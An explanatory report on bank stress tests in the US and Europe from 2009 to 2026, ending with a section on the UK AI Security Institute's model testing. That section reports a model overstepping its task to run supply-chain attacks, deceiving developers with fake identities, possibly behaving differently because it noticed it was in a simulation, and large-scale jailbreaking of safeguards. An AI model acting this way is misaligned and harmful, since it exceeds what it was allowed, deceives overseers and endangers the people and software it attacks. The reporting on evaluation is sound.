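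The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), which brought together the EU's national supervisors, tested 22 banks in 2009 and presented the results to finance officials and ministers. The 2010 test began in much the same way. CEBS wrote that the overall objective was to give policymakers better information, and the participating authorities agreed the main features in March. In May investors grew alarmed about the debts of Greece and several other governments. In June the supervisors widened the test from 26 banks to 91, and on 17 June the European Council, made up of the EU's heads of government, decided to publish each bank's results, which came out five weeks later.

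Officials had therefore planned the test to inform themselves, and then also used it to inform the markets. In the accompanying press release, *Publication of the results of the EU-wide stress-testing exercise* (2010), CEBS, the ECB and the European Commission welcomed the test's transparency "given the specific market circumstances under which banks currently operate".

In the adverse scenario of the 2010 European test, the EU economy would stand still in 2010 and shrink by 0.4% in 2011, after shrinking by 4.2% in 2009. The scenario included a fall in the value of government bonds but no government default. Seven of the 91 banks fell below the required Tier 1 ratio of 6%, with a combined shortfall of about €3.5 billion. They were five Spanish savings banks, Hypo Real Estate of Germany and the Agricultural Bank of Greece, according to *EU bank stress tests* from the Bank for International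 Settlements, an international organisation of central banks. None of the 26 largest cross-border banks had a Tier 1 ratio below 7.4%.

CEBS called the results "rather reassuring" for the banks in the sample, but it warned against complacency and noted that some banks owed their results partly to government support. Governments had put €170 billion into the banks, which accounted for about 1.2 percentage points of their average Tier 1 ratio. The adverse scenario lowered that average by only 1.1 points, from 10.3% to 9.2%. CEBS defended the scenario's severity by noting that projected loan losses were higher than in 2009, a record year. But the banks could cover most of the losses from ordinary income, which CEBS expected to hold up well.

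The 2010 European test covered two Irish banks, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, and both passed. In November 2010 Ireland had to ask the EU and the International Monetary Fund for a rescue, largely because of what its banks were costing the state. The first round of tests lost credibility because it had passed the country's banks just months before the whole sector needed a bailout, as City A.M.'s *Eight banks fail latest Europe stress test* reported. The sample left out Anglo Irish Bank, which the state had nationalised in 2009 and which had the heaviest losses in the country. CEBS added banks in order of size until it had covered half of each country's banking sector, and in Ireland two banks were enough.

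Supervisors' results from the 2011 test give a rough measure of how much they had missed in 2010. Three Irish banks started the 2011 test with an average core Tier 1 ratio of 6.2%. (Core Tier 1 was a narrower European measure of capital, made up mostly of common equity.) Without the capital they received in early 2011, the adverse scenario would have taken that average to −0.1%, with losses using up all of their core Tier 1 capital. With the new capital, the average would have been 9.8%. Two of these banks had finished the 2010 test comfortably above the minimum. The 2011 test was stricter and began a year later, when the banks had already lost more, so not all of the difference was due to errors in 2010, but it is still good evidence of a false pass.

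The 2010 test depended heavily on estimates by people with a stake in the outcome. Large banks mostly used their own models, and national supervisors reviewed the results before CEBS cross-checked them. If a national supervisor found a large capital shortfall, its own government would often have had to cover it. In the American test, banks also supplied the first estimates, but a single group of federal supervisors reviewed all 19 firms and set the final figures.

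### Europe in 2011, and Dexia

The European Banking Authority (EBA) replaced CEBS in January 2011 and tried to correct the most obvious weaknesses of the 2010 test. It measured core Tier 1 capital, set the pass mark at 5%, reviewed the banks' submissions in three rounds, and imposed its own limits where their estimates seemed too optimistic. It also published some 3,200 data points, compared with 149 the year before, according to *Publication of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test Results* by its chairman (Enria, 2011).

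The adverse scenario put EU output four percentage points below the baseline forecast after two years. Enria described this as a relatively mild recession, but he said the banks would lose as much in each of the two years as they had in 2009. He admitted that the scenario, which the European Central Bank had based on the risks of December 2010, was out of date, and that the outlook for banks had worsened significantly in the previous few weeks.

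The European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) shows that 20 of the 90 banks would have fallen short of the required capital, by a total of €26.8 billion, if judged on their balance sheets at the end of 2010. But the EBA had published its method in March and allowed banks to count capital they raised by the end of April. Enria noticed a cluster of board meetings in the last days before the deadline. The banks raised about €50 billion, and only eight then fell short, by a total of €2.5 billion.

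The EBA did not claim that the remaining 82 banks were safe. Enria said the test was "not a guarantee of the safety of individual institutions". The EBA called bringing every bank above 5% "necessary but not sufficient" and recommended that national supervisors make banks just above that line strengthen their capital if they held many bonds of troubled governments. Sixteen banks were between 5% and 6%. But Enria also said the results contained "important reassuring messages".

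Dexia and KBC, the two Belgian banks in the 2011 European test, both kept core Tier 1 ratios above 10% in the adverse scenario, which put them among the 18 strongest banks. In October 2011 the governments of Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue Dexia because it had funded long-term assets with short-term borrowing and lenders stopped renewing the loans.

Dexia's result was a false pass for investors who read its ratio above 10% as a sign that the bank would survive the autumn, and this came to light within three months. A test meant to reassure encourages that reading. The ratio was defensible as a measure of capital, but Dexia ran out of cash. The EBA's scenario made borrowing more expensive for banks but did not test whether they could borrow at all.

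### Which differences could explain the outcomes?

Enrich and colleagues described the reaction to the American results as generally positive. Insurance Journal's *Stress Test Puts Banks' Euro Zone Debt in Spotlight* (2011) reported that bank shares fell 2.1% to a two-year low on the first trading day after the 2011 European results. Investors had other news to respond to in both cases, including the worsening debt crisis in Europe.

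The table below compares the three tests. The percentages are ratios of totals that the supervisors published. They are only roughly comparable between the American and European tests, because the two sets of rules weighted assets differently.

| | US, May 2009 | Europe, July 2010 | Europe, July 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with published results | 19 | 91 | 90 |
| Losses as a share of risk-weighted assets | 7.7% | 5.0% | about 4% |
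| Share of losses covered by income | 61% | 90% | about 80% |
| Banks that fell short | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Shortfall announced | $75 billion | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Shortfall as a share of risk-weighted assets | 0.95% | 0.03% | 0.02% |

The American supervisors published enough detail for outsiders to check their work, which probably helped calm markets, but the 2011 European test is strong evidence that detail isn't enough. In 2009 the Federal Reserve could point out that its loss estimates were around the middle of the range of outside analysts' estimates, and anyone could judge whether the loss rate on a particular bank's mortgages was plausible. In 2011 the EBA published much more than the Americans had, over 900 pages, and analysts used it to run a harsher test of their own. Insurance Journal reported that a realistic stress on the bonds of the weaker euro-zone governments could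 add at least €40 billion to the capital the banks needed, sixteen times the official shortfall. Publishing the data made the EBA's work more honest and more useful to investors, but it also made it easier to see how mild the official scenario was.

Severity is a more likely explanation. Relative to the banks' size, American supervisors projected losses about 50% larger than European supervisors did in 2010, and expected income to cover much less of them. American banks held more bad mortgages, so their projected losses should have been higher. But investors cared mainly about whether the assumed losses looked worse than what they already feared. In the United States they could compare a 9.1% loss rate with the 1930s. In Europe they most feared a government default, which supervisors had left out of the test. This may also be why the low unemployment assumption did the American test so little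 harm, since investors who believed the projected loan losses had less reason to care about the forecast behind them.

The most visible difference is in how many banks fell short, and by how much. Ten of the 19 American firms did, including some of the largest, and their shortfall relative to risk-weighted assets was about thirty times Europe's in 2010. Supervisors who wanted only to calm people would not have announced that Bank of America needed $34 billion, so it was easier to believe them when they said that JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs needed nothing. European supervisors passed 84 of 91 banks in 2010, including every large one, which gave investors little help in telling strong banks from weak ones.

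The number of failures depends on the capital standard, and the American one was tougher. CEBS looked only at Tier 1 capital, with a 6% minimum. The Federal Reserve used the same minimum and reported virtually no shortfall against it. Its published results list only GMAC and Regions as needing new Tier 1 capital, $9.5 billion between them. Nearly all of the rest of the $75 billion came from a second requirement, for common equity. If the Federal Reserve had tested the same banks against the same recession using only the European standard, its results would have looked much more like Europe's.

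The EBA could have announced a more believable number in 2011. Without credit for capital raised before the results, twenty banks would have failed, with a total shortfall of €26.8 billion. That was small by American standards, but it was ten times the remaining shortfall the EBA announced. Michael Symonds, a credit analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, told City A.M. that the test was no way to restore confidence: "What was needed was for more banks to fail". The criticism is a little unfair, because the EBA had achieved a good deal by giving banks time to prepare. They raised €50 billion, worth about $70 billion at that month's exchange rate. This was almost as much as the Americans demanded, although Europe's banking system was larger. The Americans had also given credit for capital raised before the results, which reduced their total by 60%, but they still had a shortfall of $75 billion to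 announce. In Europe the credit removed over 90% of the shortfall, which left little evidence that the supervisors had looked hard.

Finding a large capital shortfall is dangerous, however, if nobody can cover it. The American supervisors announced the shortfalls with a deadline and an offer of public money, which left creditors little reason to run from the banks on the list. According to the BIS, some European governments had also set up funds for weak banks before the 2010 results, and others said that money was available if needed. In 2011 the EBA wanted the eight banks to make up their shortfalls by the end of the year, a deadline about as tight as the American one. So a public backstop alone doesn't explain why the American test calmed markets and the European tests did not.

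The American promise to support the banks came from a single government, and few investors doubted that it could pay. In Europe each country stood behind its own banks, and investors were already asking whether some of those countries could pay their own debts. A bad result for an Irish or Greek bank would also have raised doubts about the state that was supposed to rescue it. Supervisors in those countries therefore had the strongest reason to avoid finding a large shortfall, and investors had the least reason to believe a reassuring result from them.

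These explanations overlap too much for two episodes to separate them. The Americans were able to announce a large shortfall partly because the Treasury could cover it, and the Treasury's offer would have meant little if the supervisors had found no shortfall. The US economy also happened to begin recovering within months of the results, while Europe's debt crisis got worse. The only comparison that comes close to isolating one cause is between the two European tests. The second published about twenty times as much detail, but the announced shortfall stayed tiny and investors were not reassured. If the EBA had announced 20 failures in July 2011, investors might have believed it, but they might also have run on those banks, because the governments behind several of them were short of money.

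## What happened to the two aims once the banking crisis was over?

In 2010 the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which rewrote financial regulation after the crisis and required the Federal Reserve to run the stress test every year. Supervisors no longer had a panic to calm, so they could concentrate on finding weaknesses, and they found several in the early rounds. Later, banks stopped failing the test. By then they had much more capital, but they had also learned how the test worked.

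### From rejections to a round without any

From 2011 the Federal Reserve ran the test as part of an annual review of each large bank's plans to pay dividends and buy back shares. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who worked at the Treasury during the 2009 test, describes the review in a speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). The Federal Reserve could reject a plan if the bank's capital would fall too low in the scenario, or on qualitative grounds, if supervisors thought the bank was bad at working out its own risks and capital needs. A rejection limited what the bank could pay its shareholders. The Federal Reserve also projected most losses with its own models, whereas in 2009 it had started from the banks' estimates.

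In 2012, four of 19 banks fell below at least one minimum. The next six rounds went as follows.

| Year | Banks | Plans rejected | Which |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 18 | 2 | Ally, BB&T |
| 2014 | 30 | 5 | Citigroup, Zions, and the US arms of HSBC, RBS and Santander |
| 2015 | 31 | 2 | US arms of Deutsche Bank and Santander |
| 2016 | 33 | 2 | US arms of Deutsche Bank and Santander |
| 2017 | 34 | 0 | |
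| 2018 | 35 | 1 | US arm of Deutsche Bank |

Most of these rejections were qualitative. Of the five banks that failed in 2014, only Zions was short of capital. Citigroup had enough, but the Federal Reserve found that the bank couldn't properly project its losses in important parts of its global business, a discovery that no capital ratio would have revealed. One reason few banks fell short on capital was that a bank could see the Federal Reserve's estimates and reduce its planned payouts before the final result.

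In 2017, for the first time, the Federal Reserve rejected no bank's plan, although it told Capital One to improve its plan and submit it again. One explanation is that the banks had become sounder. Barr says that large banks' common equity rose from roughly 5% of risk-weighted assets in the crisis to 12% or more, and partly credits the test. Another explanation is that the banks had learned what to expect. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) found that banks' projected losses in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with those in 2014, and argued that more predictable results were less informative. Investors still learned something from the results. In *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) found unusually large share price movements and trading volumes when results came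 out, especially for riskier banks.

The Federal Reserve then largely stopped rejecting banks' capital plans on qualitative grounds, which had caused most of the failures. It exempted smaller and simpler banks in 2017 and phased out such rejections for most of the others from 2019. The public test kept its quantitative part, which banks were nearly certain to pass. Supervisors still assess how banks plan their capital, but in ordinary examinations, whose findings are confidential.

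In 2020 the Federal Reserve also stopped using the numerical result as a pass or a fail and began using it to set part of each bank's capital requirement. This part, the stress capital buffer, equals the fall in a bank's capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%. The example bank starts at 10% and ends the milder scenario at 5%, a fall of 5 points. If its planned dividends add 0.5 points, its buffer is 5.5%. Adding the 4.5% minimum gives a requirement of 10%, exactly what the bank has. Under the harsher scenario, where its ratio falls to 4.2%, the requirement would be 10.8%, and the bank would have to limit its payouts until it had made up the difference.

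A harsher scenario used to matter mainly to banks near the pass mark. Under the new rule, it raises the requirement for every bank above the floor, including the strongest, so they all have a reason to argue about the scenario and the models.

### The pandemic exercise of 2020

The Federal Reserve designed its 2020 scenario before the pandemic, with unemployment peaking at 10%. Actual unemployment passed 14% in April, before the results were due in June, so the Federal Reserve added three harsher scenarios in which unemployment peaked between 15.6% and 19.5%. Under these, the banks' combined capital ratio fell from 12% to between 7.7% and 9.5%, and several banks came close to their minimum ratio.

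The Federal Reserve didn't say which banks were weak. It published results for each bank under the old scenario, which was out of date, but only combined results for the new ones. It also stopped all the large banks from buying back shares in the third quarter and capped all their dividends, so nobody could identify the weak banks from the restrictions. This is close to the policy Goldstein and Leitner describe. The Federal Reserve had another reason for caution, because it had put the new analysis together quickly and left out the effect of government support for households.

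In September the Federal Reserve promised to publish each bank's results under two new pandemic scenarios, and in December it did. By then the banks had come through the worst months with plenty of capital. The Fed made its promise three months before it had the results, so it was not naming banks only because the news was good. If a supervisor does that, people will eventually take its silence as bad news.

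### Weaknesses that routine tests missed

Before 2008, supervisors and central banks in many countries ran stress tests of whole banking systems to find weaknesses early. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing Macro Stress Testing*, knew of none that had identified the dangers building up before the crisis, and argued that the results had given policymakers a false sense of security. They concluded that stress tests work poorly as early warnings but can work well for managing a crisis already under way.

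Part of the reason is that banks look healthiest near the end of a boom. House prices are high, so mortgages look well secured, and few borrowers are defaulting. A model fitted to those years projects small losses even for a recession. The Federal Reserve now partly corrects for this by requiring unemployment to reach at least 10% in its severe scenario. If unemployment starts at 3.5%, the scenario must add 6.5 points, but if it starts at 7%, it only has to add 3. The rule makes the test harsher in good times, but it doesn't show which assets will cause the next crisis.

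The United States had also once tied a stress test to capital requirements, for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee American home loans. In 2001 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, published the test as a regulation, including the model. Both companies kept passing, but in September 2008 the government had to take control of them, and the Treasury eventually put in about $190 billion.

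Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found two faults in how the test projected losses on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. The regulator never updated the model while the rule was in force, even as lending changed, and the model assumed too small a fall in house prices. Each fault greatly lowered the estimates of losses and of the capital the companies needed. Barr cites this case to argue against inviting public comment on the Federal Reserve's models, because every change would then need a long formal process. The case is good evidence of the harm done when a regulator fails to update a test, but weaker evidence against publishing one, since a regulator could publish its model and still revise it every year.

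Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had not yet faced the Federal Reserve's test when it failed. After a 2018 law loosened the rules for banks of its size, the Federal Reserve gave newly large banks so much time to adjust that Silicon Valley Bank would have faced its first test in 2024. The bank had about $210 billion of assets, much of them long-term bonds bought when interest rates were very low, and these bonds lost value when rates rose in 2022. Its depositors, mostly companies with far more in their accounts than deposit insurance covered, withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

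An earlier test would probably not have helped. The severe scenarios of those years combined a deep recession with the falling or near-zero interest rates usual in a recession. Bonds like those held by Silicon Valley Bank gain value when rates fall, so its most dangerous assets would have counted as a strength, and the bank could easily have passed despite the risk. In February 2023, a month before the bank failed, the Federal Reserve announced an exercise with rising rates, but it covered only the trading books of the largest banks.

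### Tests with no pass mark

That exercise was one of several attempts to separate the search for unfamiliar dangers from the test that sets capital. The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, made the first in 2015, when it decided to run an exploratory scenario every other year alongside its annual recession test. Banks could neither pass nor fail the exploratory scenario. The annual test could stay fairly predictable while the exploratory one covered risks that a recession scenario would miss.

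The first exploratory scenario, in 2017, asked the largest British banks how they would cope with seven years of weak growth, very low interest rates and growing competition from financial technology companies. The banks thought they could manage without changing their businesses much, mainly by cutting costs. The Bank of England was more doubtful, saying that the new competitors might take customers faster than they expected and make customers more expensive to keep. Because no bank had a result to defend, this disagreement could be the finding. Later exercises covered climate change and a sudden shock to financial markets. The market exercise included insurers, pension funds and hedge funds as well as banks.

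After Barr became its head of supervision in 2022, the Federal Reserve also began to run exploratory scenarios, which had no effect on capital requirements. He mentions one that combined high inflation with recession, and another in which large non-bank firms that trade with the banks failed. One version in 2024 assumed that five large hedge funds collapsed at once. The Federal Reserve published only combined results for that year's exploratory scenarios.

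These exercises remove several pressures that distort ordinary stress tests. Banks have less to gain from bargaining over the assumptions, officials can choose a severe scenario without making any bank fail, and creditors learn nothing that would make them run on a particular bank. But a bank that does badly doesn't have to raise capital as a result, so the benefit depends on supervisors following up in private, which outsiders can seldom check. There is also little evidence so far on whether exploratory scenarios reveal problems that supervisors would otherwise have missed.

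### Should banks see the test in advance?

In December 2024 bank trade associations sued the Federal Reserve because it set capital requirements using scenarios and models they had no chance to comment on. They wanted it to release drafts of both. The Federal Reserve had already expanded its disclosures in 2019, but banks still couldn't reproduce its results. It announced changes the same month as the lawsuit, and in October 2025 it proposed publishing all its models and each year's scenarios for public comment. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, acknowledged that the threat of litigation had prompted the reforms. But according to *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, she also thought they would correct the lack of transparency, the volatile requirements and the lack of an appeals process.

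The banks have a reasonable case. A model that sets a bank's capital requirement works much like a regulation, and American agencies normally have to let the public comment on regulations. Outsiders may also notice errors in the model. Under the old system, a bank whose requirement rose couldn't tell whether it had taken more risk or the Federal Reserve had misjudged it.

In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) explained that he voted against the proposal because he expected banks to exploit it. He had seen them exploit the tests when they had less information. In the late 2010s some banks bought "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.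 But they were short-term, and renewing them would have become too expensive as a real recession approached, so they would not have protected the banks in the event the test was supposed to represent. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

Banks could use a published model to find the assets it treats as safer than they are. Barr expects banks to buy those assets, and if they all do, the whole system will be exposed to the same mistake. He also expects them to spend less on their own risk management. And he thinks public comment will make the test more lenient, since a bank will complain about an assumption that raises its capital requirement but has no reason to point out one that is too lenient. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to the proposal to average results. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide,"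 she said, as Banking Dive reported.

Leitner and Williams show that secrecy can also do harm. In their example, banks are considering 200 loans, 100 good and 100 bad. The banks know which are which, but the supervisor relies on a model that passes 80% of the good loans and 40% of the bad ones. A bank earns 1 from each loan that passes and loses something on each loan that fails. If the supervisor publishes the model, banks make exactly the loans it will pass, 80 good and 40 bad. If the model is secret, their choice depends on the size of that loss.

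| Cost to the bank of a failed loan | Secret model | Published model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 good and 40 bad loans pass, 80 fail | 80 good and 40 bad loans pass, none fail |
| 1 | 80 good loans pass, 20 fail | 80 good and 40 bad loans pass, none fail |
| 5 | banks make no loans | 80 good and 40 bad loans pass, none fail |

Secrecy works well in the middle row. A bad loan has only a 40% chance of passing, so banks would lose money on average by trying one, and they make only good loans. When failing costs banks little, they try every loan, the same bad loans get through, and the supervisor also has 80 failures to deal with. In the last row, failing costs so much that even a good loan isn't worth a 20% risk, so banks stop lending, which is an extreme form of what they complain about. Leitner and Williams also find that a supervisor who can choose the pass mark and is very uncertain about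 the banks does better to publish the model.

The example leaves out Barr's point about concentration. Forty bad loans of the same kind could cause the next crisis, while forty of different kinds at different banks would be a minor problem. The example also assumes that the model is fixed, although the supervisor could keep changing it. The damage from publication therefore depends a good deal on how quickly the Federal Reserve can revise its models once the public has a right to comment on each important change.

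The two sides also disagree about how much capital is at stake. The Federal Reserve said it didn't intend to change overall requirements materially. Barr calculated that the Federal Reserve's new models for credit, market and operational risk would have left banks with capital ratios about one percentage point higher in the 2024 and 2025 tests, a difference of roughly $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its model of bank income to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model would use the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, which banks would have reason to make more optimistic.

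He would rather stop using the test to set capital. Fixed rules would set the buffers instead, high enough to make up the difference, and the Federal Reserve could keep its models secret, run several scenarios and still publish each bank's results. He admits that requirements would then be less closely fitted to each bank's risks. Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, called this idea poor policy and said it was inconsistent with the law and with the Federal Reserve's commitments to a federal court.

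### What the Federal Reserve decided in 2026

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve settled that year's scenarios after public comment and kept existing capital buffers until 2027, when it expected to have models that took account of the comments. Barr (2026) dissented from extending the buffers in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, saying the comment process was already making the tests stagnate, as he had predicted, because banks would keep buffers based on out-of-date results.

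The 2026 scenario raised unemployment by about 5.5 points to 10% and cut house prices by about 30% (regreport.info, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026). All 32 banks came through it (Daly, *US Banks Ace Fed's 2026 Stress Test*, 2026), and their combined capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform (Campbell, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, 2026). The small fall fits Barr's earlier complaint that the proposed scenario was at the mild end of the historical range, but doesn't prove it, because the fall also depends on the banks' profits and assets. Large banks then paid out more in dividends and buybacks than in 2019, the previous record.

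*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve adopted two final rules on 30 September 2026, largely as it had proposed them. The vote was six to one, with Barr against.

| Change | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public comment every year on scenarios and important model changes | Final |
| Models for the 2027 test | Final |
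| Two market shocks for banks with large trading books, with the worse result counting | Final |
| Capital buffers based on the average of the last two tests | Final, from 2028 |
| A revised model of banks' non-interest income | Proposed, with 60 days for comment |

The last item is part of the income model that Barr doubted. The second market shock makes the test less predictable, because a bank that hedges against one shock can still lose heavily in the other. However, the public will see both shocks in advance.

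TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reported that the Federal Reserve expects the changes together to reduce the year-to-year movement in capital requirements by about half. Averaging alone would do about that much if each year's result were independent of the last. Averaging helps a bank whose result varies because the scenario changes. But if the example bank has moved into riskier loans and its projected fall in capital goes from 3 points in one test to 5 in the next, averaging sets its buffer as if the fall were 4. If the bank stays as it is, its buffer reflects the full increase a year later.

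## Do government AI testers claim to show that a model is safe?

AISI has said since its first months that its tests do not certify models. Buckley (2024), in *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, reported that AISI meant its results as early warnings of harm, not as labels of "safe" or "unsafe", and that developers would still decide what to release. AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published that October, that the science was "too nascent" for outside testers to assure anyone that a particular system was safe. A month later, in *Our First Year*, AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that AISI never endorsed the safety of a particular model.

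A tester may refuse to certify models because the science is young or because its policy is never to endorse them. The first reason may weaken as the science matures, and AISI was already planning for that in 2024. It wanted to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance which test results would count as crossing them. Once a tester has such thresholds, a result below them looks much like a pass, even if the tester's policy is never to endorse models.

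AISI still had both posts on its website after it published its trends report in December 2025. It had added a note about its change of name but hadn't changed the disclaimers. AISI didn't repeat the general disclaimer in its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, but it did explain what the tests couldn't establish.

AISI and CAISI have also published joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. These mostly compare models with each other. Raconteur summarised the results for o1 as showing that it was roughly level with the older GPT-4o overall. AISI called the Kimi K3 assessment preliminary and said the model trailed the leading American ones on cyber skills. Comparisons can't show that a model is safe, because the other models may be dangerous too.

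However, AISI counted reassurance among the benefits of outside testing, arguing in the October 2024 post that testers without conflicts of interest would support public confidence.

### What people take "tested by the government" to mean

Most people never see the disclaimers. What they hear about a test comes mostly from officials, developers and journalists.

In September 2026, after news that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI worked with companies "to make models safer" and had just tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release. The statement, as quoted in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, presented the testing itself as good news without giving a result.

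On 28 September, AISI published the results of a simulated security test of Astra, run with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model went beyond its task and completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to rule them out. AISI said the test's main limitation was that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

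OpenAI had described Astra as better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". Its evidence included a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* concluded that Astra had behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested, which doesn't show that it would do so everywhere, so OpenAI and AISI can both be right. But a customer who knew only OpenAI's claim and that the British government had tested the model would have had no reason to expect what AISI found.

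Developers describe test conditions more carefully when the results are bad. After models misbehaved on the public internet during outside cyber tests, including some of AISI's, OpenAI wrote that the reduced safeguards "did not reflect ordinary deployment". This was true, but testers have to remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, so a developer can make the same point about almost any bad capability result.

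Ministers and journalists further blur the distinction between testing a model and approving it as safe. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in October that AISI was testing the newest models "to help keep people safe" (The Indian Express). In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). MLex (2026), a news service for lawyers and regulators, called AISI a "regulator" and a "watchdog", although AISI has no power to approve or ban anything.

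None of these statements is a certificate, and most are accurate. AISI has avoided explicit certification but has little control over implied certification, because other people decide how to describe its work.

### What AISI has found

AISI's published findings are mostly bad news. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. AISI also found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. Finding and fixing these flaws gave some reassurance, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5 was safe, because nobody knows how many flaws AISI missed.

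Raconteur described a larger exercise in which attackers made 1.8 million attempts to get past the safeguards of 22 models. They succeeded at least once against every model and produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. An attacker can try thousands of times, so even a low success rate matters. The published results did not name the models, so customers could not use them to choose between companies. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method for breaking even the best-defended systems.

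The 2026 cyber evaluations have drawn more attention. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and completed 22 on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

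AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had got inside. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. CEPA exaggerated the finding, describing it as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

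AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, without planting a route for attackers to find. It expected no model released in 2026 to break in. In December 2026 it announced that two had broken in, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported.

| Simulated network | Model | Result | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts | April 2026 |
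| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Claude Mythos Preview | not solved | April 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | not solved | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

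The May figures come from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. On Zero Energy, half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took less than about 15 hours, and a typical run cost $168.

These results are good evidence that AISI looks for faults and reports them. Its reports on Astra and on broken safeguards are stronger evidence of its independence than its scores for models' hacking skill, because a developer may not mind a finding that its model is very good at hacking. Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, and Epoch AI, a research group, noted that sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. AISI's evaluation helped Anthropic answer them. A finding that safeguards fail, or that a model attacks people it was not supposed to attack, does not help the developer in this way.

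### The access dispute of autumn 2026

AISI can test an unreleased model only with the developer's agreement. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. According to IT Pro, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. But Ticong, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, pointed out that Anthropic had let AISI test Mythos 5, which it had also restricted to selected American organisations.

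On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed this to Bloomberg. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier. Either US agencies had finished testing Astra by then, or the policy was newer than the US official suggested.

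Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, had already told a parliamentary committee about Mythos 5.1. He stressed that AISI's "trusted relationships" still let it test models across the industry that represented jumps in capability. Narayan lobbied Washington to change course, according to a Telegraph story summarised in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October he announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it was unclear from the announcement whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported.

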